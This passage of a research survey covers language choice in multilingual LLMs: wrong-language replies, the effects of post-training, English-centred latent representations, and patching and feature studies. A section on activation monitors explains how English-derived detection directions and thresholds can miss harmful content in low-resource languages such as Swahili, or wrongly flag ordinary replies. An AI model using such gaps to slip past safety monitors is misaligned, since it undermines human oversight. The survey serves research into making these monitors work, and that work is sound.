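Oh and colleagues examined which features of a prompt correlated with the language of the reply. They used only the simple prompts with English grammar, because the others almost always got Korean replies. The larger the share of Korean characters in a prompt, the more often the reply was in Korean. Models were also significantly more likely to reply in Korean if the prompt ended with a Korean word, even when that word was part of a short phrase that didn't affect the grammar. The language of the first word made no comparable difference.

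These are correlations, because the researchers didn't test the same prompt with only its last word changed. Their closest test was moving the instruction before or after the passage in the complex prompts. When the expected language was Korean, most prompts passed in both positions, so models don't simply answer in whichever language comes last. Script can't be the only cue either, since Indonesian and English both use Latin letters.

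The researchers also told the models to decide on a language before answering. This gave no consistent improvement and often made the results worse. On average, over 92% of the replies were in the language the model had just chosen, so the errors usually came from choosing the wrong language. A system prompt that explained which language to use in which situation helped some models and made others worse. With this prompt, Gemini's pass rate on English questions with Korean words rose from 21.7% to 96.5%, while Qwen 2.5's fell from 75.2% to 26.0%.

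The six native speakers who rated most such mismatches as a real nuisance all knew at least the basics of both languages. Someone who reads only one would probably have more trouble, but would also be less likely to write a mixed prompt.

### What post-training does to mixed prompts

Oh and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3 to find out where the bias comes from. After instruction and preference tuning, the models answered in Korean more often, both when they should have and when they shouldn't have. Versions trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers moved partway back toward English. The researchers speculate that rewarding correct results favors English because models are more reliable in it.

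Stray characters from unrelated scripts such as Cyrillic, Japanese and Devanagari were also more common after post-training. When prompts had Korean grammar, such characters appeared in 0.24% of the OLMo base model's replies, 1.9% after instruction tuning, 7.8% after preference tuning and 10.3% after reinforcement learning. In one Korean reply, OLMo wrote most of the Russian word for colonialism with a Korean syllable in the middle. The share rose similarly for Qwen, from 0.24% for the base model to 2.0% for the chat model and 9.4% for QwQ, a reasoning model.

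Marchisio and colleagues had seen something similar in Command R. Preference tuning lowered its word-level pass rate on same-language prompts from 96.2% to 90.9% with English-only data, and from 95.5% to 93.4% with multilingual data. They suggest that direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, may be the cause, because it can make both the preferred and the rejected replies in its data less probable. Words that are rare in those replies would then become relatively more likely. This might also explain the stray characters in OLMo, but neither study tested the idea.

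### English default or non-English default?

Llama 3 70B answered Korean questions in English, while GPT-5.1 answered English questions in Korean because they contained a few Korean nouns. This is partly because the models were trained differently. The OLA models almost never answered in English when the grammar was Korean, so they no longer had the problem that made Llama hard to use in Korea. Their developers may have trained them so thoroughly to answer in the user's language that a few foreign words now trigger a switch to that language. That would fit the shift toward Korean after instruction and preference tuning. Oh and colleagues offer a related conjecture, that mixed-language prompts in the training data are disproportionately paired with non-English replies, but they did not have the companies' data to check it.

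Mixed prompts don't always pull a model away from English, though. In *LinguaMap* (2026), when prompts mixed English with French questions, Qwen-3-32B answered in the right language only 7.6% of the time, yet 59.6% of its answers were correct. *LinguaMap* suggests that languages similar to English are especially vulnerable. That can't be a general rule, because Chinese was the most easily disturbed language in the retrieval experiments by Li and colleagues.

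In all but one of these cases, the reply was in the language of a part of the prompt that a person would have treated as secondary when deciding which language to use. Models answered French questions in English when the surrounding text was English, Chinese questions in English when the passages were English, and English questions in Korean when the prompt contained Korean nouns. One model also answered English questions in Hindi when the prompt included a Hindi sentence containing an instruction to ignore it. The exception is the English answers to Chinese questions with Arabic or Russian passages. No cue in the prompt explains those, so they are better evidence of a default to English from training. Both patterns would make sense if training gave each model its own language tendency, which cues in the prompt then strengthened or weakened.

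Oh and colleagues tested part of this account by changing a model's training and keeping the prompts the same. They gave OLMo 3.1 a short extra round of preference tuning on 1,079 pairs of replies to mixed Korean and English prompts, in which the preferred reply was always in the language that supplied the prompt's grammar. The model's pass rate rose from 57.4% to 66.3% on English questions with Korean words, and from 32.5% to 49.1% on English questions with Chinese words, which the new training data did not include. Preference data can therefore shift the model's leaning, although this doesn't prove that such data created it. On the complex prompts, the pass rate rose six points for Korean instructions with English passages but fell four points for English instructions with Korean passages.

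## Do models represent meaning in English before they write in another language?

A model that writes correct Chinese may still depend on English internally. Most of its pretraining text is usually English, so its middle layers might represent the meaning of an answer in something close to English, and its last layers might then turn it into Chinese. If so, a monitoring tool that reads the model's internal vectors might work in every language even though it was built from English examples.

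Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, set out three hypotheses about the middle layers:

- English-centered: the layers represent meaning in a form close to English, or to whichever other language dominated pretraining.
- Language-neutral: a concept has the same representation in every language, so English "cat" and Dutch "kat" lead to the same vector.
- Language-specific: the layers represent meaning in the language of the input.

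The hypotheses predict different results when a researcher adds a vector for some concept to a model that is writing Dutch. If the space is language-neutral, a vector made from English sentences should work as well as one made from Dutch sentences. If the space is English-centered, the English vector should work better, and if it is language-specific, the Dutch vector should work better.

### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

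The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's final step, the conversion of its internal vector into token probabilities, at an earlier layer. For the vector h at layer l, it computes

p(l) = softmax(W × norm(h(l)))

where W is the model's output matrix, which contains one vector per token, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is possible because the vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer. The result is a list of the tokens the model would favor if it stopped at that layer.

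Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Meta's Llama 2. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" and a blank for the Chinese. The smallest Llama 2 correctly filled in "花". Its middle layers decoded to "flower", even though the prompt contained no English.

Llama 2 was a natural model to examine for English representations because 89.7% of its pretraining text was in English and 0.13% was in Chinese. The researchers tested all three sizes of the model on translating words, repeating words and filling in a missing word. They chose 139 Chinese words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probability of each version directly from the lens. They also ran the tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that start with the same token as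 their English equivalents.

The largest model has 80 layers. When it translated into Chinese, the lens gave a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary in the first 40 layers, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. From layer 41 to layer 70, entropy was only 1 to 2 bits and the English word was the most probable. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word became the most probable. The smaller models showed the same sequence.

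### Why "flower" may not mean English

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens than to tokens in other languages because the model saw so much English in training. They reject the interpretation that the model translates "fleur" into English and then into Chinese.

A toy example with two dimensions shows how this could produce the same readings. Suppose the first dimension carries the meaning "flower" and the second carries the language, with negative values for English and positive values for Chinese. The token "flower" has the vector (0.9, −0.4) and the token "花" has (0.6, 0.8). A middle-layer vector of (10, 0) carries the meaning but no language. It gives "flower" a score of 9 and "花" a score of 6, so the lens makes the English token e³, or about 20, times as probable. If later layers add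 5 in the language dimension, the scores become 7 and 10, and "花" is now about 20 times as probable as "flower". The lens would show English followed by Chinese, even though the model never represented the English word as such.

The researchers supported their account by measuring how close each vector is to the output tokens in general, whatever their language. They call the measure token energy, E, and define it by

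E(h)² = average of cos²(h, e(i)) / average of cos²(e(i), e(j))

where e(i) and e(j) are token vectors. A vector that is as close to the tokens as a typical token is would have an energy of 100%. In the largest model, energy stayed at around 20% until about layer 70 and then rose to 30%, just as the Chinese word took over. If the model had first settled on the word "flower", energy would probably have risen in the middle layers too.

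The low energy also means that the lens misses much of what a vector holds. The lens can express a vector only as a list of vocabulary tokens, so it doesn't show anything that doesn't favor one token over another. That may include the context, the target language and information that later layers need.

Some of the apparent detour through English may reflect how the model splits words into tokens. When Llama 2 repeated Chinese words, all of which were single tokens, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one. In the other three languages, where only 13% to 55% of the words were single tokens, the probability of the English word rose first.

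### Content words and grammatical words

Single-word tasks can't show what happens in ordinary writing, so Schut and colleagues examined whole sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They had four open models from 2024 each write 720 sentences. For every word, they checked whether an English equivalent appeared among the tokens that the logit lens decoded from the model's layers. GPT-4o graded the closest match from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation) counted as an equivalent. The researchers checked 100 of these grades by hand.

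When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before their French equivalents, but "le" and "du" had no English word before them. Generally, nouns and verbs often had an English equivalent in the earlier layers, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did, at least in Llama and in Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere. In a Dutch sentence, the English word "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb, which suggests that the model had prepared the word in advance.

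The share of words with an English equivalent also varied by model. The table shows the shares for Mandarin.

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that appeared in English first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison because it avoids the problem of homographs, words that two languages spell the same way. When a model writes "water" in Dutch, the lens can't show whether the token "water" is English or Dutch. Of the 72 concepts the researchers used to build their prompts, more than a dozen had a homograph in Dutch or French but none did in Mandarin, so homographs can't have inflated the figures in the table.

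Tokenization may also distort the results, because the lens can show a whole word only if the word is a single token. Mixtral had no single-token Mandarin words for these concepts, which may have made English look more prominent. But Gemma's share was 30 points higher than Aya's, even though Gemma splits the Mandarin words into slightly fewer tokens (1.41 on average, against 1.47 for Aya). Training data is a likelier explanation for that gap. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models depend more on English, but Aya had the lowest share and has half as many parameters as Llama.

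The count also includes only English words, so it would leave out any German words that appeared in the middle layers while a model was writing Dutch.

### Steering with English vectors

The logit lens only reads vectors. To test whether the English-like representations affect what a model writes, Schut and colleagues changed them with steering vectors. A steering vector v is a direction that researchers add to the model's own vector as it runs:

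h(l) ← h(l) + γ × v(l)

Here γ sets how strongly v is applied. A simple way to build v is to subtract the model's vector for one concept from its vector for another. For example, v = h(love) − h(hate) should push the text toward love. In the experiment, the researchers built a topic vector for each concept from ten sentences in one of the five languages. They added a second vector, such as h(Dutch) − h(English), to keep the output in the desired language. A trial succeeded if the model's sentence contained the target word and did not collapse into stuttering or nonsense.

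In general, topic vectors built from English sentences worked best, even better than vectors built from the language the model was writing in. The English-centered hypothesis predicts this result, which is the study's best evidence for the hypothesis because the vectors changed the model's output.

This evidence is not conclusive, because ten English sentences may yield a cleaner vector than ten Dutch ones simply because the model handles English better, even if the underlying space is neutral. The vectors for a topic also had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages, so the languages share most of the representation.

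Two other experiments in the study provide evidence of such sharing. The researchers added noise to a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is" until the model could no longer give the answer, then restored its original vectors one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The important layers were similar in every language. The researchers also blended the vectors of the same question in two languages, for example 40% Dutch and 60% English. The models still gave the right city about as often as their scores in the two languages would suggest, but they tended to name it in English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found something similar for math problems in newer models. It used the logit lens to follow the correct answer through the layers, and the answer rose in much the same way whatever the language of the problem.

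Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose content words in an English-centered space, and that grammatical words are more language-specific. Wendler and colleagues describe a language-neutral space that leans toward English. Both accounts allow for shared concepts and a pull toward English. They differ on whether the shared part is neutral enough to be steered equally well using any language, and the steering results are evidence against that.

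### Models trained on other languages

A model's latent language is the language whose words its middle layers most resemble. If that language is English because English dominated the training data, a model trained mostly on another language should have a different latent language. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with three models of 13 billion parameters each. Llama 2 was trained on almost no Japanese. Swallow is a version of Llama 2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of Japanese and English.

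The researchers used 166 phrases with versions in Japanese, Chinese, English and French. Many of these take several tokens, so they scored each phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. When the output was Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers favored English and Swallow's showed a mixture of English and Japanese. In LLM-jp, English almost disappeared when the model repeated Japanese words or filled in a missing one.

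LLM-jp's listed training mix had no French or Chinese. Its middle layers leaned toward English when the output was French and toward Japanese when it was Chinese. The latent language was apparently whichever of the model's better-known languages most resembled the output language. Swallow did not always fit this pattern. It showed more Japanese when translating into French than into Chinese, which the researchers could not explain.

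They also asked, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan (April). On questions like this, where the answer differs by country, the middle layers favored an answer that suited the culture of the latent language, and later layers corrected it. The set of questions was small, but the results suggest that a latent language could affect more than the choice of words.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai et al., 2025) compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 with Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese, using translation tasks covering 13 languages. In Llama 3.1, English dominated until the last layers. In the Chinese-adapted model, Chinese dominated most layers even when the input was English. Aya's middle and later layers contained several languages, including Japanese when the task was to translate English into Chinese. English was still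 the strongest, but that example is a weak test because the prompt was partly in English.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving English out of its translation prompts. It found the same order as the earlier work, with English a strong competitor in Llama 2 7B, a weaker one in Aya 23 8B, and weaker still in Apertus 8B, a Swiss model trained for many languages. The correct word also appeared earlier in Apertus 8B. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports a consistent result for reasoning models, with Alibaba's Qwen-3 shifting toward English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese.

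These comparisons are fairly strong evidence that training data shapes the latent language. Swallow is especially useful because it is Llama 2 with extra Japanese training, which very probably caused the change. Findings about Llama 2 are therefore weak evidence about current models trained on a different mix of languages. Developers seldom publish that mix. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) tries to infer it from how well a model performs when it reasons in each language, and takes strong results in English as a sign of a large English share.

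### Different probes give different answers

Bayazit and colleagues also asked whether the latent language depends on how researchers measure it. They gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters exam questions in ten languages, none of them English, and applied three methods to the same internal vectors. The first was the logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to each layer's vector so that it better predicts the last layer's. The third method fits a cluster to the vectors of sentences in each language and calculates which cluster a new vector most probably belongs to, without decoding any words.

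The logit lens showed the most English, while the tuned lens and the clusters favored the language of the question. The disagreement was clearest in models such as Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still showed a large share of English between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network, but the clusters already indicated the question's language.

Each method has a built-in bias. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, which can hide an English stage, so Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it. The clusters are built from vectors of text in each language, so they pick up traces of the input. The logit lens uses the output matrix, so it may favor the many Latin-letter tokens that have long vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody can observe the latent language directly, so the methods can't be checked against a known answer.

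Bayazit and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the middle layers shifted little toward English. This is surprising because Llama 3's tendency to answer in English arose after pretraining. The two findings come from different tests, but together they suggest that English replies and English-like middle layers are largely separate problems, and that a developer could fix the replies without changing the middle layers.

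### Evidence from Claude

These methods all require access to a model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from small or older open models. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is an exception, as it examines several older Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how a small change at layer l affects the last layer:

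J(l) = average of ∂h(last) / ∂h(l)

The average covers 1,000 prompts and the current and later positions in each text. The lens then computes softmax(W × norm(J(l) × h(l))). Setting J(l) to the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "小" (small). Claude answered "大" (big), and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the parts of the vector that corresponded to "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer", and left the rest unchanged. Claude's answer changed to "长" (long), so the vectors that decoded to English words helped determine the Chinese answer.

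This is stronger evidence than reading words off a lens, but it is only one example, and it doesn't show that the vectors were specific to English. A language-neutral concept of bigness could have "big" as its closest token, and swapping it would have the same effect.

The label can even depend on the text researchers used to build the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) built one Jacobian lens from English text and another from Chinese text for the same model, Ministral-3-8B. The two lenses ranked different tokens first on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1% to 10% for two lenses built from different samples of the same language. With larger samples, one lens could still give a vector an English word while the other gave it a Chinese word, although this happened less often. Anthropic built its lens from text resembling pretraining data, which is presumably mostly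 English, so some of the English in its readings may come from the lens.

There is therefore good evidence that models share much of their representation of meaning across languages, and that this shared part is closer to English in models trained mostly on English. There is much weaker evidence that a model forms an English sentence and then translates it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) investigates the related question of which layers determine the output language by copying vectors between runs.

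### What this means for a monitor that reads activations

A monitor of this kind usually uses a direction w in the model's internal vectors that separates, say, harmful replies from harmless ones. For each internal vector h, it computes the score w · h and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the middle layers were fully shared between languages, a developer could find w with English examples and use it for Yoruba. This would help greatly where labeled examples are scarce, and it would work whether the shared space was close to English or neutral.

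An English-centered space doesn't guarantee this, because some languages may fit into it better than others. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested one such direction in Qwen3-32B. The direction separates the model's default behavior as an assistant from its behavior when playing another character. They found it by subtracting the average vector for role-play from the average for default replies, and repeated this in 31 languages.

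A cosine similarity of 1 means that a language's direction is identical to the English one. The values ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. The average was 0.846 for languages with a lot of text on the web and 0.577 for those with the least. Random variation explains little of these differences. Directions from two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the two languages had the same true direction, noise of that size would lower the similarity between them only to about 0.93.

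Suppose a direction for harmful content varied between languages in the same way. If harmful English text raised the score by 10, an equally strong signal would raise it by 9.1 in Spanish but only 3.8 in Swahili. A monitor with a threshold of 5 would catch the Spanish text and miss the Swahili.

Thresholds can also cause false alarms. Yoo and colleagues applied a threshold set in English, below which the model is considered to have drifted from its role as an assistant. The average default reply was above the threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages. A monitor using this threshold would flag ordinary replies in those languages as suspicious. The developer would need at least some harmless examples in each language to reset it.

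More training text doesn't always solve the problem. Chinese had a similarity of only 0.621 to English, although Qwen comes from a Chinese company and was probably trained on a lot of Chinese text. The study is also limited because it measured a persona rather than harmful content and relied on machine translations that no native speaker checked. Yoo and colleagues cite mixed results for refusal. Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages, while Oppong and colleagues found that an English refusal signal carried over poorly to four African languages. A direction for toxic text would need to be tested separately in each language.

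A monitor could instead decode the middle layers into words and search them for dangerous terms. The words for a reply in Thai could appear in English, which would help an English-speaking reviewer, but they would form a list rather than a translation. In the study by Schut and colleagues, prepositions seldom appeared in English, so a reviewer might see "medicine" and "food" without learning whether the reply says to take the medicine with or without food. A decoded word also may not affect what the model is doing. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude's internal "Spanish" with "French" while it processed a Spanish passage, Claude reported that the passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish.

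Searching for words could also produce false alarms that vary by language. Schut and colleagues found vulgar words in Llama 3.1 70B's middle layers while it was writing harmless sentences, such as a Dutch sentence about a woman who likes shopping and chatting with her friends. Such words were about three times as frequent when the model wrote in Dutch as when it wrote in English. The researchers suggest this is because Llama's safety training did not include Dutch. That can't be the whole explanation, because the training included French but not Mandarin, and vulgar words were less frequent in Mandarin than in French.

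## Where inside the model is the output language settled?

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a layer affects the language of the reply, which the logit lens can't show. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an internal vector from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the second reply switches to the first reply's language, the copied vector carried something that can set the language.

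### Copying one vector at a time

*Language Defaults Before Content* applies this method to translation, where the content can stay fixed while the language varies. Qian and Scherrer took sentences that exist in many languages and picked out those that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, might translate a Chinese sentence well into English, for example, but badly into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. The experiment then goes as follows:

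1. Run the model on the prompt it handles well. The prompt ends with the name of the target language and a colon. Store the vector at that colon after every layer.
2. Run the model on the prompt it handles badly. At one chosen layer, overwrite the vector at the final colon with the stored vector from the same layer.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and the model write its translation, with no further changes.
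4. Start again with a different layer.

Each run therefore changes a single vector out of thousands. If the translation changes, the vector may have carried the meaning of the sentence or only a general signal to write English. To tell these apart, the researchers compared four kinds of donor vector:

- Matched: the vector from the good translation of the same sentence.
- Shuffled: the vector from the good translation of a different sentence.
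- Mean: the average vector over all the good translations.
- Mean difference: the average for good translations minus the average for bad ones, which the researchers add to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

Only the matched vector holds the content of the sentence, so an effect that all four vectors produce can't come from content. The researchers also ran pairs with the same target language, such as Khmer to English and Chinese to English. The language can't change in these pairs, so any improvement has to come from content.

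### English first, then content, then the target language

In six of the 22 pairs, the good translation was into English and the bad one was into another language. Patching these pairs in Gemma before layer 15 did almost nothing. Between layers 15 and 16, the output's similarity to a human English translation jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 on a 100-point scale with the matched vector, and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one. The two averages worked at least as well. Depending on the pair, between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English. So at layer 16, the vector carries a signal for English that doesn't depend on the sentence.

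Content followed one layer later, at layer 17. In the pairs with a shared target language, the matched vector at that layer improved the translation by 1.8 points, while a vector from the wrong sentence made it 2.4 points worse. The result was clearer in a reading test with four answer options, which used questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. Accuracy was 22% when the matched vector was copied at layer 16 and 71% when it was copied at layer 17, while the shuffled vector never did much better than guessing.

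Most other target languages became transferable only at layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. A patch turned Khmer output into Chinese in 44% of cases, but Nynorsk into Swedish in only 12% and Ukrainian into Russian in 8%. Kashmiri was an exception. Gemma writes it so poorly that, from layer 17 onward, almost any donor vector displaced it.

Qian and Scherrer call the signal at layers 15 and 16 an English default. The patches alone don't prove this, because the donor vectors came from prompts for English output. The late switch to Chinese is better evidence, since a signal for the requested language should have transferred Chinese at layer 16 as well. The logit lens also showed English words rising and then fading while the model was preparing to write Nynorsk, though this may be partly because it was translating from English. Qian and Scherrer extend the default to other well-resourced languages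 in Latin script, so it may not be purely English.

The same order appeared in two other models. The table gives the layer at which each signal first had an effect and that layer's relative depth in the network.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English signal | 16 (47%) | 18 (56%) | 13 (41%) |
| Content | 17 (50%) | 19 (59%) | 14 (44%) |
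| Specific target language | 24 (71%) | 28 (88%) | 24 (75%) |

The stages are less distinct in Llama, where the English signal built up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched vector already had a slight advantage at layer 13. The bottom row is also less certain than the others because it comes from the Swedish and Russian pairs, in which few outputs switched.

Results from other methods broadly match this map. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that matter specifically for translation are at layers 13 and 14, where the English signal and the content appear in the table. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) decoded the words at each layer and found that the target language became dominant only in the last three layers of Llama 3.1 and the last four of Aya 23. That is later than layer 24, but a vector can probably determine the language several layers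 before the words become readable.

These experiments can't explain Llama 3's tendency to answer Korean questions in English, because all three models tested are base models and that tendency arose in post-training. The prompts also named the target language and gave five worked examples, unlike an ordinary question in Korean. The researchers patched one position at a time, so a failed patch doesn't show that the information was missing. Later layers could still get the target language from the worked examples, which the patch didn't change.

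### Attention heads that carry the language

The main parts of a layer are its many attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that then processes each position separately. Patching the output of one head at a time shows where the output language is settled in finer detail than patching whole vectors does.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, gave models five example translations and spoiled them in two ways. Some prompts put each translation into a different language, which kept the meaning but hid the target language. Others used unrelated sentences in the right language, which hid the meaning instead. They then restored one attention head at a time to see which damage it repaired. For each kind of damage, only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, made a large difference. The heads for language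 and the heads for meaning were mostly different, and both groups stayed much the same across 20 translation directions.

They then switched off the 1% of heads most important for language. Gemma 3 12B could no longer keep to the target language when translating from English, but it still wrote in English when translating into English. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that English is the default and that these heads are needed to override it. However, the faulty translations mixed several languages within a sentence. The experiment supports the idea that English depends less on these heads, but it doesn't show that a model always reverts to English without them.

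Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) did report a fallback to English in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that takes images as well as text, and asked it in English, German, French or Chinese to name a colored shape in a picture. They then copied each head's output from one run into another with a different picture and language. Suppose the first run is in French with a star, and the second is in German with a circle. If a head carries only the language, copying its output into the second run should make the French word for circle more likely, which neither run would have produced alone.

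Copying the 16 strongest language heads, in layers 19 to 35 of 36, changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. Copying a separate group of 32 heads that read the picture changed the shape in 82.0% of cases and never the language. The MLPs in the last few layers combine the language and the shape into a word. When the researchers kept the last three MLPs at their original values, copying the 16 language heads changed the language in only 0.9% of cases. When they replaced the outputs of the late MLPs with an average over all the languages, German and French answers fell back to English.

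Switching off the language heads affected the three languages very differently. The table shows the share of answers in English.

| Intervention | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 language heads off | 99.6% | 88.4% | 0% |
| 16 language heads and 64 further heads off | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 16 language heads off, vector at layer 8 set to its English average | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Vector at layer 8 set to its English average, all heads on | 0% | 0% | 0% |

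Gandikota and colleagues searched for the 64 further heads separately in each language. In Chinese, switching off those 64 alone had no effect, and neither did switching off the original 16 along with 64 random heads. Chinese therefore has two routes to the output, either of which is enough to keep the answer in Chinese: the 16 language heads, and an early trace in the residual stream that many other heads and the late MLPs read. French has a weaker second route, and German has none that the researchers could detect. They don't explain the difference, but Alibaba probably trained the model on far more Chinese than German. The heads that read the picture also produced vectors whose closest word was always English or Chinese, even when the question was in French.

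Switching off the 16 heads was less effective on harder material. It produced English in only 23.7% of cases when the answers were drawn objects, compared with 62.7% when they were four simple shapes. Setting the heads to their average output for English still produced English every time. The mechanism also works on prompts without an image, where adding a single vector built from these heads turned English answers into Chinese in every case, into French in 65% and into German in 60%.

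These experiments make it hard to name one layer where the language is settled. In Qwen3-VL, the vector at the end of the prompt holds most of the information about the language from layer 4 onward, but changing it at layer 8 has no effect because attention heads in later layers add that information back. A patch succeeds only if no later layer undoes it, so the layers in Qian and Scherrer's map are best understood as the points where a change starts to persist.

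Attention heads that help set the output language may also be needed for other tasks. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, looked for heads that attend to an English fact in the prompt while the model writes that fact in another language. In Qwen2.5 7B, most of the strongest were in layers 14 to 23 of 28. Blocking 25 of them cut the model's accuracy on German exam questions from 40.6% to 7.1%, even though the questions and answers were in German. Blocking 25 random heads left accuracy at 39.6%. *Translation Heads* and *How VLMs Plan What's Next* found heads that handle language fairly separately from meaning, but a developer who switches off heads to control the language could still make the answers worse.

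### Sparse features and transcoders

Heads are parts of the network's design, and researchers can also look for structure in the vectors themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vector h from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ a(1) × d(1) + a(2) × d(2) + … + b

Each direction d is called a sparse feature because its activation a is zero for most inputs. The term b is a constant. *Language Defaults Before Content* uses a dictionary of about 262,000 features for Gemma 3 4B, whose vectors have 2,560 dimensions. Of these features, 100 to 150 are active at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so a feature that is active only on Chinese text is called a Chinese feature.

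A sparse autoencoder describes the vector at one layer but not what the model does with it next. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted MLP output in that layer and every later one:

m(k) ≈ sum over layers l ≤ k of D(l→k) × z(l)

Here z(l) lists the feature activations at layer l, and D(l→k) specifies what each feature adds to the MLP output at layer k. Researchers can use these contributions to trace how a feature in an early layer affects later features and finally the next word.

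In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one to 1 for a feature equally active in all. Scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the end, so language-specific features cluster at the two ends of the network. The pattern was the same in a model trained without any English, so the sharing of features across languages in the middle layers doesn't depend on English.

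Near the output, each language has a few features that are active on more than half of its tokens. The researchers set these features to zero for one language and added those of another, with strengths taken from a translated prompt. The matching word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking. Making it the top choice usually required changing other features too or tuning the strengths, so these features are only part of the mechanism. The dominant training language had fewer such features than the others. This fits Lasnier and colleagues' finding that output stays in English without the English language heads. Most of this work used models with at most 178 million parameters, although Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern across its layers.

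### A feature can encode the language without controlling it

Sparse features do not seem to capture everything that triggers the switch to English in Gemma. Qian and Scherrer tested this at the layer where the switch first appears. Whole donor vectors put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, but adding the features associated with the English target, removing those associated with the original target, or doing both left the share at 0% to 5%, the same as with no intervention.

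The dictionary seems to miss the relevant direction. The 50 most relevant features accounted for only 48% of the difference between the two sets of vectors at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the English signal takes effect, compared with 80% at layer 13 and 76% at layer 17. Doubling the number of features to 100 barely helped.

For closely related languages, the result was the reverse. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features accounted for 91% to 95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, yet changing those features didn't change the output language. Copying the entire vector changed it in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% without any patch. The vector at that position clearly encodes the choice between Nynorsk and Swedish, but something else controls which one the model writes in, perhaps information at other positions.

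This comparison depends on how well the dictionary rebuilds the vectors. The rebuilt vectors were 90% to 96% accurate in Gemma but only 45% to 73% in Qwen3.5 9B, so the failure of sparse features in Qwen is weaker evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B they were too poor for the researchers to run the test. A better dictionary might contain the missing English feature.

### What happens just before an unwanted switch

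The patching experiments concern the start of a reply, but many errors begin in the middle, when a model writing in Thai or Arabic suddenly produces a Chinese word. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) collected such replies from two versions of Gemma 2, two of Qwen3, and Llama 3.1 8B, using only questions whose answers should contain no Chinese. They identified the Chinese feature as the one with the largest gap between its average activation on Chinese text and on text in other languages. They then aligned the replies so that the first Chinese token was at position 0, and averaged the feature's strength at each position around it.

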